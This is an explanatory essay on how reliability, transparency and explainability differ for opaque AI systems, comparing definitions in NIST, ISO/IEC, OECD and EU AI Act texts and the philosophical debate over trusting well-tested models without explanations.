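# Explainability, reliability and transparency in governing opaque AI systems

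## Reliability, transparency and explainability as separate properties

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. Older systems applied rules that people wrote. Many current ones use machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit past examples, and nobody chooses or reads most of those numbers. The resulting system can perform well even though no one, including its developers, can say why it produced a particular output. A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, whether because the system is complex, its owner keeps it secret or the person lacks expertise.

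Someone deciding whether an organisation may use an opaque AI system needs to know whether it works, whether its owner has told people enough about it, and whether anyone can explain its outputs. These are separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

*Reliability* means performing as required, without failure, under stated conditions and over a stated time. Calling a credit model "reliable" therefore tells readers little unless the claim specifies which applicants and years it covers and how many errors would be too many. *Transparency* is the extent to which information about a system and how it is made, tested and used is available to those who need it. *Explainability* is the extent to which people can give true and understandable reasons for a system's outputs. A fluent account that does not match what the system computed does not meet this definition,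 because the reasons it gives are not true.

*Validity* is evidence that an output means what people take it to mean and suits how they use it. *Interpretability* is the extent to which a person can understand the system's inner workings. Official documents distinguish these terms differently.

### Four systems that pull the properties apart

| System | Performs well? | Information available? | Reasons available? |
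|---|---|---|---|
| SAD PERSONS, a published checklist for suicide risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| SCHUFA's older credit scores, where simple in form | Yes, by the company's account | Not to the people scored | Yes, to insiders |
| A neural network that reads medical scans | Yes, where tests bear it out | Varies with the maker | No |
| A language model with public weights | Varies with the task | In large part | No |

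Hospital staff have used the SAD PERSONS scale with patients who come in after harming themselves. The letters of the name stand for risk factors, such as sex, age and depression, and staff add up the points. Anyone can look up the rule, so it is about as transparent as a scale can be. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tested it and other scales on 4,000 episodes of self-harm at English emergency departments. Patients harmed themselves again within six months in 28% of the episodes. The usual measure of such a scale is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. SAD PERSONS reached 51% and a modified version 49%, while random guessing would give 50%.

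Other studies report somewhat different results. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a systematic review, found that each version had a sensitivity of around 20%, the share of people who went on to attempt suicide that it flagged. *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales* found a much better area under the curve, 0.80, when comparing 266 people who died by suicide with 143 who died in other ways, but half of those who died by suicide had scored as low risk.

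The German credit agency SCHUFA kept a simple scoring rule secret. SCHUFA says one of its methods is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This can be done with a calculator. (SCHUFA also uses gradient tree boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so not all of its scores are simple.) In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's scoring method as a trade secret. According to Blasek (2025), the protection covered details including the formula, the weights and the way the agency formed comparison groups. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, could name some of the inputs, such as the number of current accounts and mobile phone contracts, but said hardly anyone knew the exact calculation. SCHUFA says it disclosed its procedures to the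 data protection authority, so the same score could be transparent to a regulator but opaque to the person refused a loan.

In medical imaging, by contrast, testers can measure a system's reliability even when nobody can explain its outputs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. Suppose one of them uses a deep neural network, a model that passes an image through many layers of arithmetic, to mark suspected bleeding on head scans. Testers can run it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count the misses and false alarms at each hospital. But nobody can turn the arithmetic into reasons that a radiologist would recognise. Rost is more hopeful, and holds that reviewers can examine the decision logic of most authorised devices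 because the algorithms are fixed. Fixing the algorithm does help with testing, since last year's results still apply to the same model, but it doesn't explain why a deep network marked a particular scan.

The last case is a large language model, which produces text using billions of learned numbers called weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, though not the training data. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and inspect every weight. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access of this kind may not reveal the causal pathways behind a specific output. Such models are partly explained, because researchers have methods for finding some recognisable structure inside them, but there is still no complete account of why a model gives one answer rather than another.

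Validity can fail even when test results look excellent. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, reports an area under the curve of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But "criminal" in the data meant only that a court had convicted the person or that the police wanted them, and Durán argues that no degree of accuracy at sorting the photographs could justify the belief that someone is a criminal because of their face. Pointing to the facial measurements behind an output would not justify it either. Durán does allow the reply that an explanation might at least expose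 a network that ignored everything scientifically relevant. The example is part of Durán's case for computational reliabilism, the view that evidence that a process is reliable can justify trust in its results without insight into how it works.

### Where opacity comes from, and what removes it

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: deliberate secrecy, observers' lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning itself. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs each with a remedy. Legislators could counter secrecy by pushing decision-makers towards open-source systems, although companies and governments have strong interests against this. Lack of expertise calls for better education and for independent experts who advise the people affected. The main remedy for complexity is to switch to a model that humans can understand, though it may be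 less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes instead that the system explain itself, and suggests this would help with both complexity and lack of expertise. This is easier than replacing the model, but it only works if the explanations are true.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given opacity a stricter definition. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, and *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

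This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a moment, so "is this system opaque?" is an incomplete question. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process (one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention). Someone who counted every operation on the computer chip could call even a ten-line scorecard opaque, while someone who asked only for the criteria and the weights would call it clear. Quite a few disputes about whether a system is a black box are probably about how much a particular person needs to know.

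The definition also shows why disclosure has limits. Publishing a secret scorecard removes the opacity by telling applicants what they did not know. Publishing a language model's weights does not, because no human can follow billions of numbers through a calculation. A better method of analysis might help, since Humphreys accepts that new mathematics could remove the opacity of some simulations. Rost, who builds on Burrell, similarly holds that forced disclosure could deal with the opacity of a proprietary sentencing tool such as COMPAS, but that full access to weights and training logs does not settle the matter for the most capable models.

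Germany has recently tried disclosure as a remedy for secrecy in credit scoring. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court, LG Bayreuth, ordered a credit agency to tell a woman how each stored item had affected her scores, by stating what the score would have been without it. Several banks had refused her small loans. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score based on twelve criteria, which PwC Legal describes as set out in published explanatory material. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can calculate the score themselves.

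Consumers still complained. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes cases that advice centres recorded between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts could not accept a score of 695. Others could not work out why their score had dropped, or got only general replies when they asked. Another person asked what their home had to do with their finances. vzbv warns that these selected cases do not show how common such problems are. The complaints also differ in kind. A person who cannot apply the published criteria needs an expert's help. The question about the home concerns validity, and answering it would require evidence that people who have recently moved miss more payments, which further disclosure of the formula would not provide.

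### How "transparency" came to stand for "explanation"

In public administration, transparency long meant access: citizens, journalists and parliaments could see the documents. This assumed that people who saw a document could understand it or find somebody who did. That assumption fails for complex models, because almost nobody learns anything from a file of weights, even when they can see all of it. Policy writers responded by asking directly for understanding, which they still called transparency.

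The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a principle on transparency and explainability that covers general information about a system, notice that one is dealing with AI, and help in understanding and challenging an outcome. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, reports a discussion in Singapore that separated the two terms, using transparency for openness about the whole system and explainability for the reasons behind an outcome. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, criticises the conflation of the terms and uses "transparency" in a third, much narrower sense, to mean telling people that AI is involved.

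The shift also suits owners, because a company can give explanations while keeping the model, the data and the test results private. Outsiders then learn only what the owner chooses to tell them, and can't choose what to examine as they could with disclosure. For example, a lender could give every refused applicant three reasons and call this transparency without ever publishing an error rate.

One mistake that follows is to reject a well-tested system because it is complex. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that the desire for transparency should not be "simply a concession to institutional biases against new methods". Chen's report compares such systems to aspirin, which doctors prescribed correctly long before they fully understood how it worked. But Cofone and Strandburg also observe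 that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that the decision-maker chose the complex one in the first place. An organisation should therefore measure how much performance it would lose before it debates whether to use a more explainable model.

A plausible explanation does not prove that a system is good. If a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, it will produce a reason, but Debevoise considers that reason almost certainly inaccurate. Even a true explanation is not enough. Staff can account for every point in a SAD PERSONS score, but that does not show that the score predicts suicide risk accurately.

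Owners of AI systems sometimes use complexity as an excuse for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the developer of even the most inscrutable model can disclose the model's objectives, the characteristics of its training data and its pattern of errors.

### A lender with a choice of models

A hypothetical lender makes 36,000 loans a year. Borrowers default on 2,160 of them (6%) and repay the other 33,840. The lender currently assesses applications with a scorecard that any loan officer can read, a short table of points for income, past arrears and similar factors. It is considering replacing the scorecard with a machine-learning model. The developers expect the model to reduce defaults, but nobody at the lender can follow how it reaches a score.

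At the same volume, each percentage point off the default rate would mean 360 fewer defaults a year, so the offer is worth considering seriously. But the 6% figure covers only applicants the scorecard accepted, and the lender does not know how those it refused would have behaved.

For this lender, reliability means that predicted defaults closely match actual ones, among the kind of applicants it receives and over the life of the loans. Validity depends on what the developers counted as a default, because a model that predicts one late payment may be poor at predicting who will never repay. Transparency requires the developers to give information to the lender, and the lender to give some to its regulator and applicants. Explainability matters whenever a refused applicant asks why they were turned down.

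The lender should also find out why the model is opaque. If an outside developer is withholding the details, the lender can demand them in the contract. If its own staff cannot read the documentation, it can hire someone who can. If the model is too complex for anyone to follow, neither step will reveal the reasons for its decisions, and the lender has to decide whether test results are enough, whether a separate explanation method can be trusted, or whether a better scorecard would do nearly as well.

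## How governance frameworks define the three properties

A lender that buys a model will find the words "reliable", "transparent" and "explainable" in its supplier's brochure, its auditor's checklist and its regulator's rules. The official documents these draw on define the words differently, and two of the documents give "explainability" and "interpretability" opposite meanings. Each definition requires different evidence, so a lender can collect the wrong documents by mistake.

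### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and in any sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) contains the definitions and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for every other characteristic of a trustworthy system.

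NIST takes its wording for validation and reliability from international standards. Validation is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. To meet this definition, the lender must write down what the score is for before testing it, and a model validated for small personal loans would need validating again for mortgages. Reliability, as defined earlier, covers a stated period of use. NIST extends that period to the system's entire lifetime, so the lender must keep testing after launch to meet this definition.

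NIST adds two measures, accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, and NIST wants accuracy figures to come with details of the test method and with test cases that represent the expected conditions of use. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including unanticipated uses. The two can conflict. For example, a model tuned closely to last year's applicants may predict their behaviour very well but do badly once a recession changes who applies. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so an organisation could follow the framework and still choose a lax threshold.

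NIST distinguishes the other properties by the questions they can help people answer: "what happened" in the system (transparency), "how" it made a decision (explainability), and "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user (interpretability). It defines transparency more fully as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This includes information about the training data, the design choices, and who decided to deploy the system and when. Explainability is a representation of the system's operating mechanisms, and interpretability is the meaning of its output, given the system's purpose. An organisation following these definitions would keep records, describe how the system works in terms that suit the reader's role and skill, and tell users why it made a particular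 prediction.

Neither of the last two definitions requires the description to be true. NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the chapter refers to, includes accuracy as a principle of explanation. An organisation that copied its definitions from the framework alone would leave out accuracy.

The chapter also lists "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable, alongside secure but unfair systems and transparent but inaccurate ones, though it does not ban them. NIST accepts that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and that analysis can reveal the trade-off without settling it. It wants organisations to resolve it openly, with reasons, after weighing the risks, costs and benefits in context. A lender that chose the opaque model would therefore need to explain in writing why the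 gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

NIST is concerned about opaque systems because it is hard to determine whether they are accurate, secure or fair, and to keep checking as they change. This is a strong argument against a system whose owner withholds information, but a weaker one against a system like the head-scan network, which testers can check against known diagnoses.

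NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these subjects appears in the definitions above, though the passage on fairness could change. NIST appears not to have published a draft of the revision by early December 2026. It has published drafts of related documents, including *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on testing, and a set of templates for public documentation.

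US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may confuse anyone searching for the current text. The bank regulator OCC (2026) explains the change in a footnote to its guidance for examiners. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified in September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### The same two words, the other way round

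*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers the question "why did the model produce this output?" It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers "how did the AI model arrive at this output?" The paper acknowledges in a footnote that NIST takes the opposite view.

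Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' survey of financial regulators shows that the meaning of explainability is unsettled. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors describes a meaningful explanation as insight into how a system makes its decisions. All three are closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. Their paper isn't entirely consistent either, since it later describes a general requirement that a model be explainable as to "how it arrived at an outcome".

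A refused loan shows what the swap does in practice. Chen imagines an applicant called Alice, who gives a bank all the information it needs and receives a rejection without a reason. Suppose the bank's model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, and that the bank could produce three documents about her case:

- A log records the data the model received, the version that ran, its estimate of an 11% risk of default, the bank's cut-off of 8%, and the refusal.
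- A technical description sets out how each tree sorts an application and how the model combines the results into the 11%.
- A letter tells Alice that her income of £30,000 was too low for the amount she wanted, and that the bank would have lent to her at £45,000.

| Document | Property in NIST's terms | Property in the Institute paper's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Transparency | Transparency |
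| Technical description | Explainability | Interpretability |
| Letter | Interpretability | Explainability |

If the bank's contract requires an "explainable" model, a supplier that follows NIST could think the technical description is enough, while the bank expects to be able to write the letter. The two sets of definitions also give the model itself opposite labels. Nobody can follow several hundred trees at once, but a separate method might still find the main reasons for a refusal. The model would then be explainable but not interpretable under the Institute paper's definitions, and interpretable but hard to explain under NIST's.

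Differing definitions also affect how to read general claims about models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that inherently interpretable models are explainable but that the reverse does not hold. A reader who applies NIST's definitions to that sentence will get the relationship backwards. The safest contract names the required document or spells out the question to be answered, rather than relying on "explainable" or "interpretable".

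Even a precise question may have no yes-or-no answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a supervisor asking whether a model is explainable may have to conclude "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and the assessor's requirements. The bank and its regulator would still have to agree how much detail Alice's letter needs.

### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define explainability in their joint standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this is meant to answer "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. The definition is therefore consistent with the Institute paper's view rather than NIST's, even though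 NIST adapted its description of an AI system partly from the same standard. For Alice, the important factors would be her income and the size of the loan. The bank would not have to show that refusing people with her income is good lending, which is a matter of validity.

The same standard defines a system as transparent when appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. This information can include the system's performance, limitations, design choices and data sources, though the standard states that some disclosures would breach security, privacy or confidentiality. The newer ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) sorts the information an organisation might disclose into a common taxonomy, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes the aims of explainability and approaches to achieving it. Neither document sets a minimum level of transparency or explainability for credit models.

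ISO and IEC define reliability in more than one way. The definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness, includes a time period and stated conditions, and NIST adopted it. ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. A tester using the first definition would count failures over a period of use, while one using the second might run the same input repeatedly and compare the outputs.

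These tests can give different results. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same input may produce different outputs. Such a model could look unreliable when a tester repeats a question, yet make few serious errors over a year. A scorecard with one weight entered incorrectly would give the same wrong score every time. The word "intended" should rule that scorecard out, but only if the tester checks what its designers meant it to do.

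Robustness varies as well: TS 5723 refers to a variety of circumstances and 22989 to any circumstances, which no tester could demonstrate.

### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are not legally binding, but many governments have endorsed them. One principle covers transparency and explainability together, and another covers robustness, security and safety.

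The 2024 text qualifies only one duty in the first principle, the duty to help people understand an output. Organisations should give plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". The owner of an opaque model could argue that this is not feasible, but it would still have a duty to give Alice enough information to challenge the refusal. That might mean telling her what data the bank held about her and how to ask a person to review the decision.

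Combining transparency and explainability in one principle makes it easier to claim progress on both while improving only one. If a bank added a notice saying "an AI system assessed this application", it would become more transparent, but Alice would know no more about why it refused her application.

The robustness principle requires systems to function appropriately throughout their life cycle, whether in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. It specifies no measure of error, so an organisation that wanted to show compliance would have to take its tests from elsewhere, such as the NIST framework or an ISO/IEC standard.

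### Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, while one that builds a model for its own use is normally both provider and deployer.

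Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life cycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. It must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The article gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, so providers will depend heavily on technical standards to show they have reached it.

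Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires and, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording requires the provider to tell deployers what explanatory tools come with an opaque model, but it does not require the provider to build a model whose every output someone can explain.

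Article 13 also uses "interpret" in a sense closer to NIST's than to the Institute paper's. A loan officer needs to know that 11% is an estimated chance of default within, say, two years, and that the figure is less dependable for self-employed applicants. The officer can know both even if they can't follow the model's decision trees.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. The new dates are:

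- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already on the market or in use before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under this exemption as long as the design stays the same. A bank that retrains its credit model every year would need to find out whether retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

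For AI in regulated products, the amending law also lets the European Commission limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 15, where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. A hospital buying a scan-reading system therefore can't yet be sure which parts of Article 13 its supplier will have to meet.

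The word "transparency" can mislead here too. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows "transparency rules" applying from 2 August 2026. These rules, set out in Article 50, are mostly about telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. A supplier could truthfully advertise that it meets these transparency rules without having given the bank any error rates.

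### Where the frameworks conflict

| Framework | Term | Question answered | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Does the system do its intended job, and keep doing it? | A stated use, representative tests, monitoring results |
| NIST | Transparent | What happened? | Records of data, design, deployment and outputs |
| NIST | Explainable | How did the system decide? | A description of the mechanism, suited to the reader |
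| NIST | Interpretable | Why this decision, and what does it mean? | Reasons for the output, in context |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Explainable | Why this output? | Reasons for the output |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Interpretable | How did the model arrive at it? | A path from input to output that a person can follow |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Explainable | Why this result? | The important factors, in understandable form |
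| ISO/IEC 22989 | Transparent | What should stakeholders know? | Appropriate information about the system |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Reliable | Does it perform without failure? | Results for a stated period and stated conditions |
| OECD | Transparency and explainability | Can people understand and challenge outputs? | Notices, general information and, where feasible and useful, the factors or logic |
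| OECD | Robustness, security and safety | Does it function properly, even under misuse? | No specific measure |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency | Can the deployer interpret and use the output? | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy and limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Does it perform well and consistently? | Declared accuracy levels and metrics, resilience measures |

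The frameworks also disagree about whether transparency includes explanation. NIST treats the two as separate, while the OECD combines them and the introductory text of the AI Act describes transparency as including appropriate explainability. A report that a system "meets transparency requirements" could therefore mean that the system gives reasons for its outputs, or only that it has the required documentation.

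The frameworks also differ in who should receive information. Article 13 serves the deployer, the OECD principle includes the people affected, and NIST's definition covers anyone who interacts with the system. A bank could receive flawless instructions under Article 13 and still tell Alice nothing. Her right to an explanation would have to come from elsewhere, such as Article 86 of the Act.

The most important conflict for opaque systems is over what to do when a model performs well but nobody can explain it. NIST calls such a system undesirable and leaves the decision to the organisation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial institutions use complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and have adequate safeguards. In the guidance they summarise, insurance supervisors are more cautious and suggest that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are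 high or the explanation tools are limited.

The texts are firmer about performance than about explanation. The OECD and Article 13 qualify their provisions on explaining outputs with "where feasible" or "where applicable", but neither the OECD's robustness principle nor Article 15's requirement for appropriate accuracy has a similar exception for systems that are hard to test.

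## Deciding whether good performance can justify use without reasons

An organisation with a well-tested model that nobody can explain has to decide whether to use it. Philosophers have debated this decision mainly using medical examples. One side holds that good evidence of performance can justify relying on a system without knowing the reasons for its outputs. Most of the critics discussed here accept that this is sometimes true but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

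### The comparison with medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI with drugs that doctors prescribed before anyone knew how they worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set out the comparison before criticising it. Aspirin, mentioned earlier, is one example. Another is lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

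1. Doctors may prescribe a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows if good trials show that it works.
2. The trial evidence justifies the prescription, and a theory of the mechanism is not needed.
3. An opaque model resembles such a treatment, because it relies on patterns in data without a theory behind them and nobody can say why it gives a particular output.
4. Good trial evidence can therefore justify using an opaque model, at least for the task that the trial covered.
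5. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who prefers one because it is simpler must show a benefit that makes up for the loss.

Without such a benefit, London wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

Medical history supports the second step. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. They could explain why they operated this way, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many women had therefore gone through a more damaging operation for a plausible but mistaken reason.

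The third and fourth steps are less secure. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski identify three shared features behind the resemblance: reliance on associations, lack of theory, and opacity. They point out that these features don't imply that trials will work, even for drugs. Medical practice has shown that trials give dependable results despite all three. So a trial could measure a model badly even if the model shares all three features with lithium.

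Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison is more useful as a source of research methods, and researchers have already used it that way. In one trial they describe, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast cancer screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The researchers could compare the two groups without explaining how the AI classified any scan. Early results, published in 2023, showed similar cancer detection rates and a much lower workload for staff in the AI group.

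### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make a more general argument that they first developed for computer simulations. No human can follow every step of a large simulation, so scientists could hardly ever believe a simulation's result if they had to do so first.

Durán and Formanek's solution adapts process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from a bad machine is luck and gives little reason to expect another.

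In Durán and Formanek's version, a person who believes a statement because of a reliable computer simulation is justified in believing it. The person does not have to follow the steps inside the simulation.

Durán and Formanek go beyond Goldman's theory by requiring anyone who calls a process reliable to be able to give reasons for saying so. Those reasons need support as well. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from randomly placed households. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the result, however good the rest of the simulation is. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. In practice a reviewer has to stop somewhere, and knowing where would help later reviewers.

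They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models in different ways and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented travel between populations.
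- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system's design and results make sense.

Durán and Formanek treat verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which may reflect one person's quirks. They offer no way to measure how much each source adds.

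Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. In their hypothetical example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also criticise using a second program to explain the first, because the second may be opaque too, and staff would then need a reason to believe its explanation. However, Durán and Jongsma are closer to their critics than the title suggests, because they still count information about a system's inner workings as evidence of reliability and at one point call it necessary.

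The final version of Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2026) sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, meaning whether the developers built sound concepts and established knowledge into the system. The third is scrutiny by people competent to judge the results.

The network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" did well on the first type but failed the second, because its developers had used no theory or evidence about crime. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, did well on both when it picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A correction then came from the third type, when other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses and the team behind the finding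 accepted limits on its use.

Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict. Two reviewers could therefore assess the same file in good faith and reach opposite decisions. The theory is more useful for deciding what evidence to ask for than for judging when there is enough of it.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that how much reliability is needed depends on the stakes. In an example they borrow, someone who needs to make a deposit sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and remembers that the bank usually opens on Saturdays. That memory is a good enough reason to go home if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. Likewise, police who use a robot to map radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory need a much lower error rate than most users of AI.

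Schmidt and Blatt also doubt that most users could judge the evidence. They want this done by independent certifiers, who would need to know the system's main components, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers expect. An organisation that relies on performance instead of explanation therefore still needs its supplier to disclose a good deal about the system.

### What a good record leaves out

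Good past performance is evidence only about cases like those the model has already handled. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell. The virus mutates, the symptom becomes less common, and the model gets worse. Someone who knew that the model relied on this symptom could have predicted the decline. If the model is opaque, staff may discover the problem only after the errors have started.

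Reliabilists can reply that every claim of reliability holds only under certain conditions. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. On this view, an organisation should use a system only under the conditions in which it was reliable, and watch for changes in those conditions. This advice is sensible but hard to follow with an opaque system, because deciding which changes to watch for depends partly on knowing what information the system uses.

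The comparison with medicines looks weakest here. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies work in much the same way from one town to the next. But a model's accuracy, unlike aspirin's effect, may depend on the make of the scanner, how staff fill in records or which patients doctors refer.

Drug trials have a similar problem, since ordinary patients are often older or sicker than the people in the trial, and doctors have to guess how far the results apply. But a doctor can ask whether a patient's kidney disease will affect how the body clears a drug, while with an opaque model nobody may know which differences matter. Models are far easier to retest, however. A hospital can run a scan-reading model on last year's scans without putting patients at risk, which it could not do with a new drug. It therefore seems better to demand local tests before each new use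 than to refuse opaque models altogether.

A system with a low average error rate can also fail disastrously on rare occasions. Humphreys has argued that one sufficiently serious error can be reason enough to stop trusting a system, even if it hardly changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software had tried to fit a 64-bit number into a space meant for 16 bits. Engineers had reused that part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

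Durán answers Humphreys by distinguishing bad luck from a fault. If staff run the system again under similar conditions and get the same serious error, the error is almost certainly systematic. They should then look for the reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For instance, the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a woman as a drug misuser because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Nobody had checked that the system could tell her prescriptions from her pets'.

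This helps someone investigating an error more than someone deciding whether to approve a system before any serious error has happened. The rerun test is also of limited use for many neural networks. A fixed network normally gives the same output for the same scan, so the test would class nearly all of its errors as systematic, including isolated ones. And finding the cause of an error may require the kind of knowledge that opacity makes unavailable. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names opacity about errors as one of three main problems for the theory. Another is that a system's reliability can't be separated from facts about its internal workings.

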